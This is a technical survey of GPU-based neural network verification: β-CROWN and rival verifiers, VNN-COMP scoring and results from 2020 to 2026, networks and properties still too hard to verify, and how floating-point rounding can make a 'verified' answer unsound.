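In 2020, most exact verifiers for image networks still relied on linear programs (LPs) or mixed-integer solvers. Several groups were trying to move the bounding step to the GPU, and β-CROWN was one of five such designs from 2020 and 2021. It performed best on a set of queries that most of the groups used, and α,β-CROWN has since won the annual competition six times in a row.

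### Rival ways to use the GPU

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) cuts the network into pieces between its layers. Each neuron at a cut gets two copies of its input, one produced by the earlier layer and one received by the ReLU. The copies must agree, so the method adds their difference to f, weighted by a multiplier. Once the multipliers are fixed, each piece is a separate small problem with a formula for its minimum, so the GPU needs no LP solver.

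In the small network, we call the copies a₁ and a₂, and b₁ and b₂. The method adds ρ(a₁ - a₂) + σ(b₁ - b₂) to f, which leaves f unchanged when the copies are equal. If both multipliers, ρ and σ, are 0, the copies are independent and the bound is -0.4, as in interval arithmetic. Next, we set ρ = -0.5 and σ = 0.5.

- The first piece is -0.5x + 0.5(x - 0.5), which equals -0.25 for every x.
- The second piece is 0.6 - ReLU(a₂) + 2 ReLU(b₂) + 0.5a₂ - 0.5b₂. With the triangle relaxation, its minimum is 0.1.

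The sum is -0.15, the same as the LP's answer. CROWN finds these two multipliers without a search, because -0.5 and 0.5 are the coefficients of a and b in its backward pass when α is 0.25. Lagrangian decomposition has to search for a multiplier for every hidden neuron. Wang and colleagues note that this search needs many iterations to converge, and that the resulting bound is only as tight as the LP's.

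De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, started from a tighter relaxation than the triangle, one that relates a neuron's output to each of its inputs. This relaxation has a constraint for every subset of the inputs, or 1,024 constraints for a neuron with ten inputs. The method therefore works with a small "active set" of constraints and keeps adding the ones that the current solution violates most. (On the small network it would gain nothing, because each neuron has only one input and the relaxation is then just the triangle.)

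BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound) appeared at about the same time as β-CROWN. It combined Lagrangian decomposition with filtered smart branching (FSB), a splitting rule that tests a shortlist of neurons. Another competing verifier, *Fast and Complete*, tuned the slopes α but left out the split constraints.

### The common test

Most of these groups reported results on the same three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. Each table entry gives the average time and the number of timeouts. BaBSR is the older splitting rule based on quick estimates, and MIPplanet is a mixed-integer solver adapted to neural networks.

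| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP with BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36 | 2,871 s, 49 | 2,751 s, 39 |
| MIPplanet | 2,850 s, 68 | 2,418 s, 46 | 2,302 s, 40 |
| Lagrangian decomposition with BaBSR | 808 s, 20 | 506 s, 10 | 266 s, 4 |
| Active sets with BaBSR | 382 s, 7 | 166 s, 3 | 190 s, 2 |
| Fast and Complete | 695 s, 17 | 496 s, 9 | 106 s, 1 |
| BaDNB | 309 s, 7 | 166 s, 4 | 10.5 s, 0 |
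| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 s, 6 | 118 s, 3 | 6.1 s, 0 |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s, 3 | 78 s, 2 | 5.7 s, 0 |

Wang and colleagues copied the rivals' figures from earlier publications, so the hardware varies from row to row. Different hardware could explain a factor of 1.5 between two rows, but not the factor of 20 between the first and last rows on Base.

The active-set verifier came closest to β-CROWN in the number of properties solved when both used BaBSR. On Base, it solved 93 and β-CROWN solved 94. It averaged about 12,000 branches at roughly 30 per second, while β-CROWN averaged 510,000 at more than 2,000 per second. Its tighter relaxation made the tree about 40 times smaller, but each bound took so much longer to compute that the verifier was slower overall. According to Wang and colleagues, the relaxation was also hard to implement efficiently.

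BaDNB is the best comparison for judging the bounds, since it also ran on a GPU and used the same FSB rule as the faster version of β-CROWN. β-CROWN took 38% to 54% of BaDNB's time on the three networks. On Base, β-CROWN bounded about 14 times as many subproblems per second but needed over five times as many branches. BaDNB probably had some tighter bounds or chose better splits, but it bounded subproblems too slowly to finish sooner.

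### How much of the gain came from the GPU?

The LP verifier, *Fast and Complete* and the first version of β-CROWN all chose their splits in much the same way. Comparing the LP verifier with *Fast and Complete* therefore shows roughly what GPU bounds with tuned slopes contributed, and comparing *Fast and Complete* with that version of β-CROWN shows what the multipliers β contributed.

| Change | Base | Wide | Deep |
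|---|---|---|---|
| LP to GPU bounds with tuned α | 3.4 times faster | 5.8 times | 26 times |
| Adding β | 3.1 times | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| BaBSR to FSB | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |

By this estimate, β contributed nearly as much as the whole move to the GPU. The estimate is rough because β-CROWN also tunes hidden-layer bounds together with the bound on f, which accounted for about 15% of the time on Base in a separate test, and its code had other improvements. However, every run stopped after an hour, so the table understates the gains of any step that removed timeouts. This affects the first row most, because the LP verifier had the most timeouts.

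Even on a single processor core without a GPU, β-CROWN with FSB solved 96 of the 100 Base properties, while the LP verifier solved 64. The splitting rule accounts for part of this difference.

### A fast search against tighter relaxations

Other researchers also tried to get past the convex relaxation barrier, using tighter relaxations without branch-and-bound. PRIMA added constraints on groups of neurons. SDP-FO used semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices that can describe how pairs of neurons vary together. Both are incomplete and compute a single bound per property.

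Wang and colleagues stopped β-CROWN's search early and compared it with both methods on networks trained on adversarial examples. The upper limit in the table is the share of images for which an attack found no violation.

| Network | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits CNN-A-Adv | 43.4%, over 20 h | 44.5%, 136 s | 70.5%, 21 s | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 32.8%, over 25 h | 38.0%, 344 s | 46.5%, 32 s | 65.0% |
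| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 39.6%, over 25 h | 37.5%, 34 s | 41.5%, 50 s | 53.0% |

Each entry gives the share of images verified and the average time per image. On the first network, β-CROWN verified more images than PRIMA, closing most of the gap to the upper limit, in less than a sixth of the time. On the last network, it verified four percentage points more of the images than PRIMA but took longer.

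Wang and colleagues compared the bounds themselves on 100 images for each of two networks, so the comparison does not depend on counting images near the threshold. β-CROWN's bounds were consistently tighter than SDP-FO's and took an average of 3 minutes instead of 178. Unlike SDP-FO, β-CROWN got past the barrier by splitting.

In 2021, a simple bound that ran thousands of times per second was the better choice on most of these networks. Tighter relaxations still had value, and later versions of α,β-CROWN gained a great deal from cutting planes once the verifier could use them inside the same fast backward pass.

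### How the competition is scored

VNN-COMP, the annual competition, tests the tools on many kinds of network instead of three. A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with its own time limit, and these limits may total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost.

The current scoring works as follows:

1. A correct "verified" or "violated" earns 10 points.
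2. A wrong answer costs 150 points.
3. "Unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing.
4. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get a score in proportion. A negative total counts as 0.
5. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

The penalty can outweigh many correct answers. On a set of 1,080 sentence-classification queries in 2026, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers but lost 12,900 for 86 penalties, so its score on that benchmark was 0. Without the penalties, its score would have been 89.2, enough to move it from fourth place to third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

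Equal weighting also makes some queries worth far more than others. For a tool tied with the leader, each query in a 12-query benchmark on control systems is worth about 8.3 points of the final score, while each sentence-classification query is worth about 0.09. Solving queries in more benchmarks also helps. In 2026, CORA finished ahead of Bright despite solving fewer queries (1,776 to 2,048), because it solved queries in 13 benchmarks and Bright in 11.

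Totals from different years are not comparable. The highest possible score is 100 times the number of benchmarks, so it was 1,200 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2026. Each score is also relative to that year's best tool, so if every tool solved twice as many queries, the scores would stay the same. The rules have changed as well. Until 2023, fast tools received a time bonus, and the penalty for a wrong answer was smaller in 2022 than it is now. The tasks have also become harder. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) notes that the networks and properties grew in size and complexity every year from 2020 to 2022.

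### The record from 2020 to 2026

The first edition of the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP, in 2020, did not run the tools on common hardware or rank them overall. OVAL, which combined Lagrangian decomposition with a splitting rule learned by a graph neural network, was among the strongest on the CIFAR-10 queries. α,β-CROWN entered in 2021 and won that year's competition.

| Year | Winner | Runner-up | New that year |
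|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no overall ranking | - | first edition |
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | common file formats and hardware |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | automated evaluation, common format for counterexamples |
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | higher penalty for wrong answers |
| 2024 | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | two scored tracks, no time bonus |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | short published papers by the entrants |
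| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | a richer language for properties, VNN-LIB 2.0 |

VeriNet, another branch-and-bound tool that uses bound propagation, also came third in 2022, according to VNN-COMP. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, counted the 2024 win as the fourth in a row for Huan Zhang's team, which has won twice more since.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, changed considerably over these years. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), its team lists two main additions for that year: BICCOS, which infers cuts from subproblems that the search has already proved, and GenBaB, which extends branch-and-bound to activation functions other than ReLU. Clipping followed in 2025.

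For the last three years, the scores and the number of solved queries in the main track can be set side by side.

| Year | Benchmarks | Winner's score | Runner-up's score | Solved by winner | Solved by runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 1200.0 | 1000.8 | 2,285 | 1,760 |
| 2025 | 16 | 1566.9 | 1430.2 | 2,575 | 2,437 |
| 2026 | 24 | 2344.0 | 2278.6 | 3,164 | 3,108 |

In 2024, α,β-CROWN had the top score on every benchmark. The runner-up solved 77% as many queries as the winner that year, 95% as many in 2025 and 98% as many in 2026. These percentages are only a rough measure because the benchmarks changed from year to year, but the lead has clearly shrunk. Second place in 2024 is also less certain than it looks in the table, because NeuralSAT and CORA lost points for correct answers in an unexpected format.

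In 2026, the main track had 3,373 queries.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Properties proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, and Vibecheck on 15. More than half of the 65-point gap between them came from a single set of 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers. α,β-CROWN found 36 violations there and Vibecheck found 22, and neither tool proved a single property. Most of the winning margin therefore came from better attacks on one unusual type of network and had nothing to do with bounds or splitting.

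### How the main rivals work

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses the methods of logical satisfiability solvers. It treats the phase of each neuron as a true-or-false variable and assigns phases one at a time. After each assignment, it bounds the network to check whether a violation is still possible. When it reaches a dead end, it records a clause that stops the search from trying the responsible combination of phases again. In the small network, the dead end where b is active and a is inactive would give the clause "b is inactive or a is active". This clause contains the same information as the unshortened BICCOS cut from that subproblem.

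PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, carries shapes called zonotopes forward through the network. A zonotope describes each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between -1 and 1. In the small network, x is one such unknown, and each unstable ReLU adds another for its relaxation error:

- ReLU(a) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁
- ReLU(b) = 0.25x + 0.0625 + 0.1875e₂

Substituting these into f cancels the x terms and leaves 0.475 - 0.25e₁ + 0.375e₂, which is at least -0.15. The forward pass gives the same bound here as CROWN's backward pass with the best slope. PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ReLU networks. On a CPU, it also accounts for rounding errors in its own arithmetic. The program is closed source, with a free licence for academic research.

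CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also uses zonotopes and processes them in batches on the GPU. It splits inputs and neurons at the same time. It repeatedly encloses the inputs that could still violate the property to shrink the region, much as clipping does. CORA began as a tool for analysing dynamical systems, and it can check a network that controls a moving vehicle over a period of time.

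Vibecheck is the newest of the four. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using mostly Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues list its components as bound propagation, zonotopes, the related star sets, a mixed-integer solver, α-CROWN-style slope tuning and a GPU branch-and-bound search. Its developers say the search may be partly new, but most of the other components come from published work.

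Vibecheck's second place shows that the techniques behind α,β-CROWN are no longer hard to reproduce. A team of two people and a coding agent came within 3% of the score of a tool that had been in development for more than five years. Unlike the first developers, they had access to published papers and much of the code, and they could test each change on many benchmarks that had been in use for years. Bak also had long experience in the field as the developer of nnenum, an earlier verifier. The result is better evidence that an expert can now build a strong verifier quickly than that a coding agent could have invented the methods.

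### What a verifier can solve without branching

SuperSimple, a minimal baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, shows how much of the competition needs a search. It runs a gradient-based attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, using auto_LiRPA to compute the bounds. It never splits the problem into subproblems, and it returns "unknown" if none of the three methods settles the query.

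It solved 46% of the queries in 2026, finding 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proving only 27% as many properties. An attack alone therefore accounts for most of the "violated" answers in the competition, while most of the proofs need something stronger than a single bound.

The difference is greatest on the larger image networks. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, SuperSimple found all 33 violations that α,β-CROWN found but proved none of the 127 properties. Hardware is probably part of the reason, because SuperSimple ran on the CPU machine with about 100 seconds per query. On a GPU, α-CROWN might have proved some of them.

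On a benchmark of malware classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved all 150 queries and SuperSimple solved 149, more than Vibecheck, PyRAT or CORA. Kaulen said one aim was to identify benchmarks like this, which are now too easy to distinguish the best tools. When such a benchmark contributes 100 points, it brings the leading tools' final scores closer together.

### Does α,β-CROWN dominate?

Six competition wins in a row are strong evidence, but they don't show that the winner is the best tool for every user. The evidence is mixed on the four main reasons for doubt.

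Participating teams can propose benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the teams vote for it. Teams have a reason to vote for problems their own tools can handle, so if most of them use similar methods, the selection could favour those methods.

However, the voting does not seem to have favoured α,β-CROWN over its rivals. Benchmarks with fewer votes go into a second, extended track, where α,β-CROWN did even better. In 2024, PyRAT scored 83% as much as α,β-CROWN in the main track but only 44% as much in the extended track. In 2026, α,β-CROWN had the top score on all six extended benchmarks. VNN-COMP's organising committee also includes developers of the rival tools Vibecheck, CORA, NeuralSAT and NNV, as well as Christopher Brix, a co-author of the BICCOS paper.

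**Teams tune their tools for each benchmark.** Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that teams choose the settings before they see the final test queries. However, the teams already know the networks and the kind of property. For the collision-avoidance networks, the α,β-CROWN team replaced nearly all of the tool's default stages. A new user with an unfamiliar network would start from the defaults and might see much weaker results. The organisers list reducing the amount of tuning as an improvement for future competitions.

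NeuralSAT's developers say they use no tuning, so its results partly show how much tuning matters. In 2025, it solved 95% as many queries as α,β-CROWN, so careful tuning was not necessary for a good result. In 2026, on a larger and more varied set, it solved only 83% as many. That gap could come from tuning, other differences between the two tools, or both.

**The hardware may suit GPU tools.** Each team chooses one of three machines of equal cost. Two have a GPU, and the third has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. Equal cost is a reasonable standard for someone who rents computing time, but it doesn't help someone who only has a laptop. The CPU machine was still competitive in 2024, when the tools in second to fifth place all used it. In 2026, the top eight tools all ran on GPU machines, although NNV, in fifth place, used the GPU for only one of its methods. nnenum, which stayed on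 the CPU, fell from fourth place in 2024 to eleventh in 2026.

CPU tools remain competitive on small networks. On two benchmarks in 2026, nnenum and α,β-CROWN both solved every query. nnenum also had the shortest start-up time of any entrant, at 0.9 seconds compared with 5.6 for α,β-CROWN. The competition no longer rewards speed within the time limit, so α,β-CROWN leads in the number of queries solved, not necessarily in speed. On the first 14 collision-avoidance queries in Ladner and colleagues' list, for example, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.1 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 1.5 to 2.4.

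**Different verifiers may solve different queries.** In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn (2024) tested CPU and GPU verifiers on 79 networks as an ordinary user would, without having the developers adapt each tool. They found that no single verifier was best on all queries, and that a portfolio of verifiers could do better than any one of them.

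One measure of each tool's contribution was the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. It is the number of new queries a tool solves when the tools are added to a portfolio one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Suppose tool A solves 90 queries, tool B solves 85, and 80 of these are the same. A contributes 90 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 50. B contributes 85 or 5, so its value is 45. The Shapley value gives B full credit for the five queries that only it can solve, which a ranking by totals doesn't show.

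The study is older than BICCOS and clipping, and the 2026 results show much less to gain from combining tools in a portfolio. α,β-CROWN solved every query on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. On the other 11, it left 209 queries unsolved, about 6% of the total, and these are the only queries that other tools could have added.

Of these 209 queries, 77 concern vision Transformers. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth, reported all 200 properties in the vision Transformer benchmark as verified, including these 77, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. Under the rules, a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and none did. If the proofs are right, ACT is far ahead on this type of network. But it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN, so the result needs an independent check before anyone relies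 on it.

Brix and colleagues observed in 2024 that the best tools seemed to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a GPU, and in 2026 Ladner and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the leading tools. A user with an unfamiliar network therefore has good reason to start with a verifier of this kind. It is less clear which one to choose, since Vibecheck solved at least as many queries as α,β-CROWN on 14 of the 24 main benchmarks.

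## Which networks and properties are still too hard?

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN left only about 6% of the main-track queries unsolved. This figure overstates how close verification is to being finished, because benchmark proposers often shrink their networks to suit the tools. Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark for the object detector YOLO replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. The vision Transformers have only two or three layers, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps two of its original four networks.

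### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The competition's VGGNet16 benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In its smallest input regions, only one pixel can change. The first layer has 3.2 million neurons, but each takes its input from a 3×3 patch of pixels, so one pixel affects only 576 of them. The others have fixed values and need no relaxation. The change spreads through later layers, but if it is small enough, most neurons there stay stable too.

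Much smaller networks can be harder. α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries unresolved on two vision Transformers, one of which has only about 75,000 parameters. These queries allow every pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. The tool also left 28 of 180 queries unresolved on classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, where the time limit is short.

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how many inputs could change. Their queries compare two copies of a network, which together have 2,068 neurons.

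| Share of inputs that can change | Average unstable neurons | Queries solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 17 | 41 |
| 1/4 | 36 | 40 |
| 1/2 | 83 | 35 |
| All | 406 | 24 |

Going from half of the inputs to all of them multiplied the number of unstable neurons by almost five.

Even networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool ReluSplitter, which supplies one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable. For example, if x lies between -1 and 1, a neuron with input x + 2 is always active and outputs x + 2. The expression 2 + ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) always equals this output, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows any result from 1.5 to 2.5, although the true value is 2.

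Depth also makes verification harder because relaxation errors in one layer widen the bounds in the next, which makes more neurons unstable and their triangle relaxations larger. In Davis and colleagues' tests, Marabou with the BaBSR rule solved about a third fewer queries on a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons than on one with two such layers.

Difficulty also depends on how close f comes to 0. If we replace the constant 0.6 in the small network with c, the true minimum is c - 0.5, and the best bound without splitting is c - 0.75.

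- If c is above 0.75, α-CROWN proves the property without a search.
- If c is at most 0.5, the input x = 0.5 is a violation, which an attack can find.
- If c is between these values, the property holds but the verifier has to split or add a cut.

Enlarging the input region can therefore make a query harder at first, then easier once the region contains violations that an attack can find.

### Timeouts on networks trained to be verifiable

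Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including computed bounds in the training objective. Konstantin Kaulen used one such method, MTL-IBP, to train six image classifiers for the benchmark Challenging Certified Training. The method combines the loss on adversarial examples with a loss based on interval arithmetic. Each dataset has a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, and a wider version of it.

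Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the tool also proved that no allowed change alters the label.

| Network | Images | Largest change | Timeouts | Share of runs | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
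| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 1,433 | 14.33% | 60.28% | 85.37% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 658 | 6.58% | 66.04% | 83.54% |
| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 401 | 4.01% | 28.35% | 41.89% |
| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 236 | 2.36% | 27.81% | 41.21% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 134 | 1.34% | 35.49% | 57.19% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 132 | 1.32% | 34.60% | 57.74% |

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out without a result. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about 35 days of computing time.

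These timeouts make it hard to tell which network is more robust. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, the wide network has the higher standard accuracy but a certified accuracy almost six percentage points lower. If every timed-out property were true, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary CNN-7. Both networks have a known violation on roughly 11% of images, estimated by subtracting certified accuracy and timeouts from standard accuracy. The wide network's lower certified accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from undecided queries, and a developer who chose by certified accuracy could reject the more robust network.

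The networks trained for changes of up to 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than those of the same design trained for 2/255, even though the region to verify was larger. One likely reason is that training for larger changes does more to keep the network's interval bounds tight. It also lowers accuracy, from about 84% to 57%.

For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these queries, 18 of which had timed out in the original runs. α,β-CROWN solved 38, proving 27 and finding violations in 11. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, also found 11 violations but no proofs.

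### What has to fit in memory

Some networks exhaust the GPU's memory before they reach the time limit. Bound propagation has to store:

- the network's weights
- the coefficients of the linear bounds, known as A-matrices
- the slopes α and multipliers β for every subproblem in the batch

To bound all the neurons in a layer, the backward pass uses a matrix of coefficients with one row for each of those neurons and one column for each neuron in the layer it has reached. For two layers of 4,096 neurons, this matrix takes 67 MB, the same as the weights between the layers. For the first two layers of VGGNet16, a full matrix would take about 41 terabytes. auto_LiRPA avoids this by storing only the coefficients between nearby neurons in convolutional layers and by skipping stable neurons.

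*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts two methods from large-model training to divide this data between two GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the A-matrices. Fully sharded data parallelism (sharding) splits only the weights. It assembles each layer's full weight matrix just before processing that layer and deletes it afterwards.

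| Network | Method | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU with two | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 262,144 neurons | Tensor parallelism | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB | none |
| Eight layers, 4,096 wide | Sharding | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | none |
| Digit classifier, six layers of 256 | Sharding | 1.54 GB | 1.54 GB | 10 rounds |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-medium | Sharding | 0.96 GB | 0.93 GB | 5 rounds |
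| CIFAR-100 ResNet-large | Sharding | 4.61 GB | 4.64 GB | not needed |

The network in the first row has 4,096 inputs and about 1.07 billion weights, more than VGGNet16 has. But it has only one layer of ReLUs, and the test measured memory use, not whether the tool could prove a useful property.

Tensor parallelism halves the memory but can make the bounds much looser, because it uses interval arithmetic for some hidden layers to limit communication between the GPUs. On digit classifiers, this shifted the bounds by almost nothing with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four and by up to 792 with six. The bounds remain sound, but those for the six-layer classifier are too loose to be useful.

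Sharding leaves the bounds unchanged, but it saves almost no memory during a search because the slopes take up most of it. The six-layer digit classifier has 1.5 MB of weights and, with a batch of 4,096 subproblems, about 1.5 GB of slopes. ResNet-large has 95 MB of weights and over 4 GB of slopes, but α-CROWN proved its property before any branching. The experiments therefore don't show that a second GPU lets the search handle larger networks. Dividing the slopes between GPUs might make that possible, but the paper leaves this to future work.

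### Smooth functions and attention

Splitting quickly reduces the relaxation error for a smooth curve, although it never makes the curve exactly linear. For z² with z between 0 and 1, the straight line above the curve is up to 0.25 too high. Splitting at 0.5 reduces the largest error to 0.0625, and splitting both halves reduces it to about 0.016.

GenBaB (2025) adds this kind of splitting to α,β-CROWN. It can split the input of a sigmoid, sine or other nonlinear operation at points other than 0 and compute new lines for each part. The search can still prove many properties, but it is no longer complete, because when the minimum is exactly 0, the bounds may approach it forever without settling the query.

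Transformers are harder still because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. For a product pq, the linear lower bound from auto_LiRPA's product rule can be too low by as much as vw, where v and w are the widths of the ranges of p and q. Halving the range of p only halves this maximum error. Attention also uses softmax, which involves exponentials and a division.

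The α,β-CROWN team simplified its two competition Transformers to keep them within reach. Besides using few layers, the team replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation once training ends. The networks label only 60% and 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 queries. (The team had already removed the easiest queries and those with known violations.)

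### Controllers in a feedback loop

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects the next state it receives. To prove that a vehicle avoids an obstacle for 50 steps, a verifier may have to bound 50 copies of the controller and the equations of motion. The stability proofs that Li and colleagues describe need to cover only one step, because the condition to prove is that an energy-like function falls at each step, but the engineer first has to find such a function.

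The simplest way to follow the system over time is to draw a box around all possible states after each step, but these boxes can grow quickly. The upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, so ten such turns, with a new box drawn after each, would multiply the area by about 1,000.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep more information by expressing later states as linear bounds in terms of the initial state. Their tool, CLIPPER, can split neurons, the initial state or the state at an intermediate step. On 12 benchmark problems, it proved six of the eight specifications that hold. It failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft-docking problem with four, as did every other tool in the comparison. The proofs cover a discrete-time version of each system, not its continuous motion.

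### Comparing two runs

An ordinary robustness check compares altered inputs with one fixed example. Global robustness requires any two similar inputs in a region to produce similar outputs. Both inputs can vary, so the verifier has to bound two copies of the network together.

Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, splits on the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two copies, requiring it to be at least 0 in one subproblem and at most 0 in the other. On 230 queries about collision-avoidance networks, a method without splitting solved 42. Of the remaining 188, SABRE solved 67, while splitting neurons in the individual copies solved at most 12. More than half of the 230 queries remained open after seven minutes each, although the networks have only about 300 neurons. On a CIFAR-10 network, SABRE solved fewer queries than the methods that split individual neurons.

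SABRE is also incomplete, because the sign of a difference doesn't determine whether either neuron is active. In the small network, two inputs that differ by at most 0.1 give values of f that also differ by at most 0.1. If the second input is larger, each ReLU output can rise by up to 0.1 and cannot fall. The relaxation allows ReLU(b) to rise by 0.1 while ReLU(a) stays the same, which would change f by 0.2. No real pair of inputs does this, since a is active whenever b is. SABRE can't rule this case out by splitting further, because the sign of every difference is already determined.

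### Changing any few pixels

Some attacks change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The smallest box that contains all such images is the whole image space, so an ordinary query would have to prove that every possible image has the same label. The alternative is to check each combination of pixels separately, but for five pixels in a 28×28 image, there are about 2.4 trillion combinations.

A linear bound can cover all these combinations at once. The verifier calculates how far each pixel alone could lower the bound and adds up the five largest amounts. This is fast, but the resulting bound is often too loose. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He et al., 2026) therefore splits the combinations into groups. One group might contain every combination that changes at least two pixels in a certain part of the image. If the bound for a group isn't tight enough, FOCUSBRANCH divides the group further, and it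 uses a mixed-integer solver for the last cases.

FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 queries (87%) with five changed pixels and 30 minutes per query, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool. Changing six pixels instead of five gives about 130 times as many pixel combinations, and the share of queries verified fell to 57%. Most of the networks tested had fewer than 5,000 neurons.

### The distance to language models

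Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the smaller competition Transformer whose count is available. At 32-bit precision, its weights would take 4 terabytes, not counting any A-matrices or slopes.

VGGNet16 shows that size alone doesn't rule out a proof, but language models are large and also have most of the other difficulties. They have dozens of attention layers with smooth functions and input-dependent normalisation. They also generate text one token at a time and feed each token back as input, so a property of a whole answer involves many runs of the network, as with a controller.

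The competition's sentence-classification benchmark avoids most of this by verifying only a small network placed after a language model, Sentence-BERT. Sentence-BERT turns a sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The small network, with 128 hidden neurons and about 4,200 parameters, uses these to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The input region is the smallest box containing the lists for a sentence and a set of generated rewordings. A proof covers every point in that box, but another rewording with the same meaning may lie outside it.

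## Can a "verified" answer be wrong?

A "violated" answer is easy to check, because it comes with an input that anyone can run through the network. A "verified" answer usually comes with nothing to check. The mathematics behind it is reliable: in exact arithmetic, any α between 0 and 1 and any non-negative β give a valid bound. But the answer can still be wrong for other reasons:

- The verifier computes its bounds in floating point, and rounding can push a bound above 0.
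- The deployed network also runs in floating point, often adding numbers in a different order, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the function that the verifier analysed.
- The verifier's code may contain bugs.

### Rounding in the verifier

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. The next such number above 1 is roughly 1.00000012, and any result in between rounds to one of the two. Suppose a verifier computes a lower bound by starting from 1.00000012, subtracting 0.00000004 four times and then subtracting 1. The exact result is about -0.00000004, which does not prove the property. In 32-bit arithmetic, each small subtraction rounds back to 1.00000012, so the verifier gets +0.00000012 and discards the subproblem as proven.

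Rounding can give a bound the wrong sign only if the bound is within rounding error of 0. Few bounds are that close, but a search may discard hundreds of thousands of subproblems, and it often stops tuning a bound as soon as the bound passes 0. One wrong sign invalidates the whole proof, although the property may still be true.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) found that the α,β-CROWN code ignores numerical error when it computes bounds. MN-BaB adds a small constant in certain places. DeepPoly and DeepZ, two older bound propagation methods that run on the CPU, add error terms throughout. PyRAT's allowance for rounding errors applies only on a CPU, so it didn't cover any bounds PyRAT computed on the GPU in the 2026 competition.

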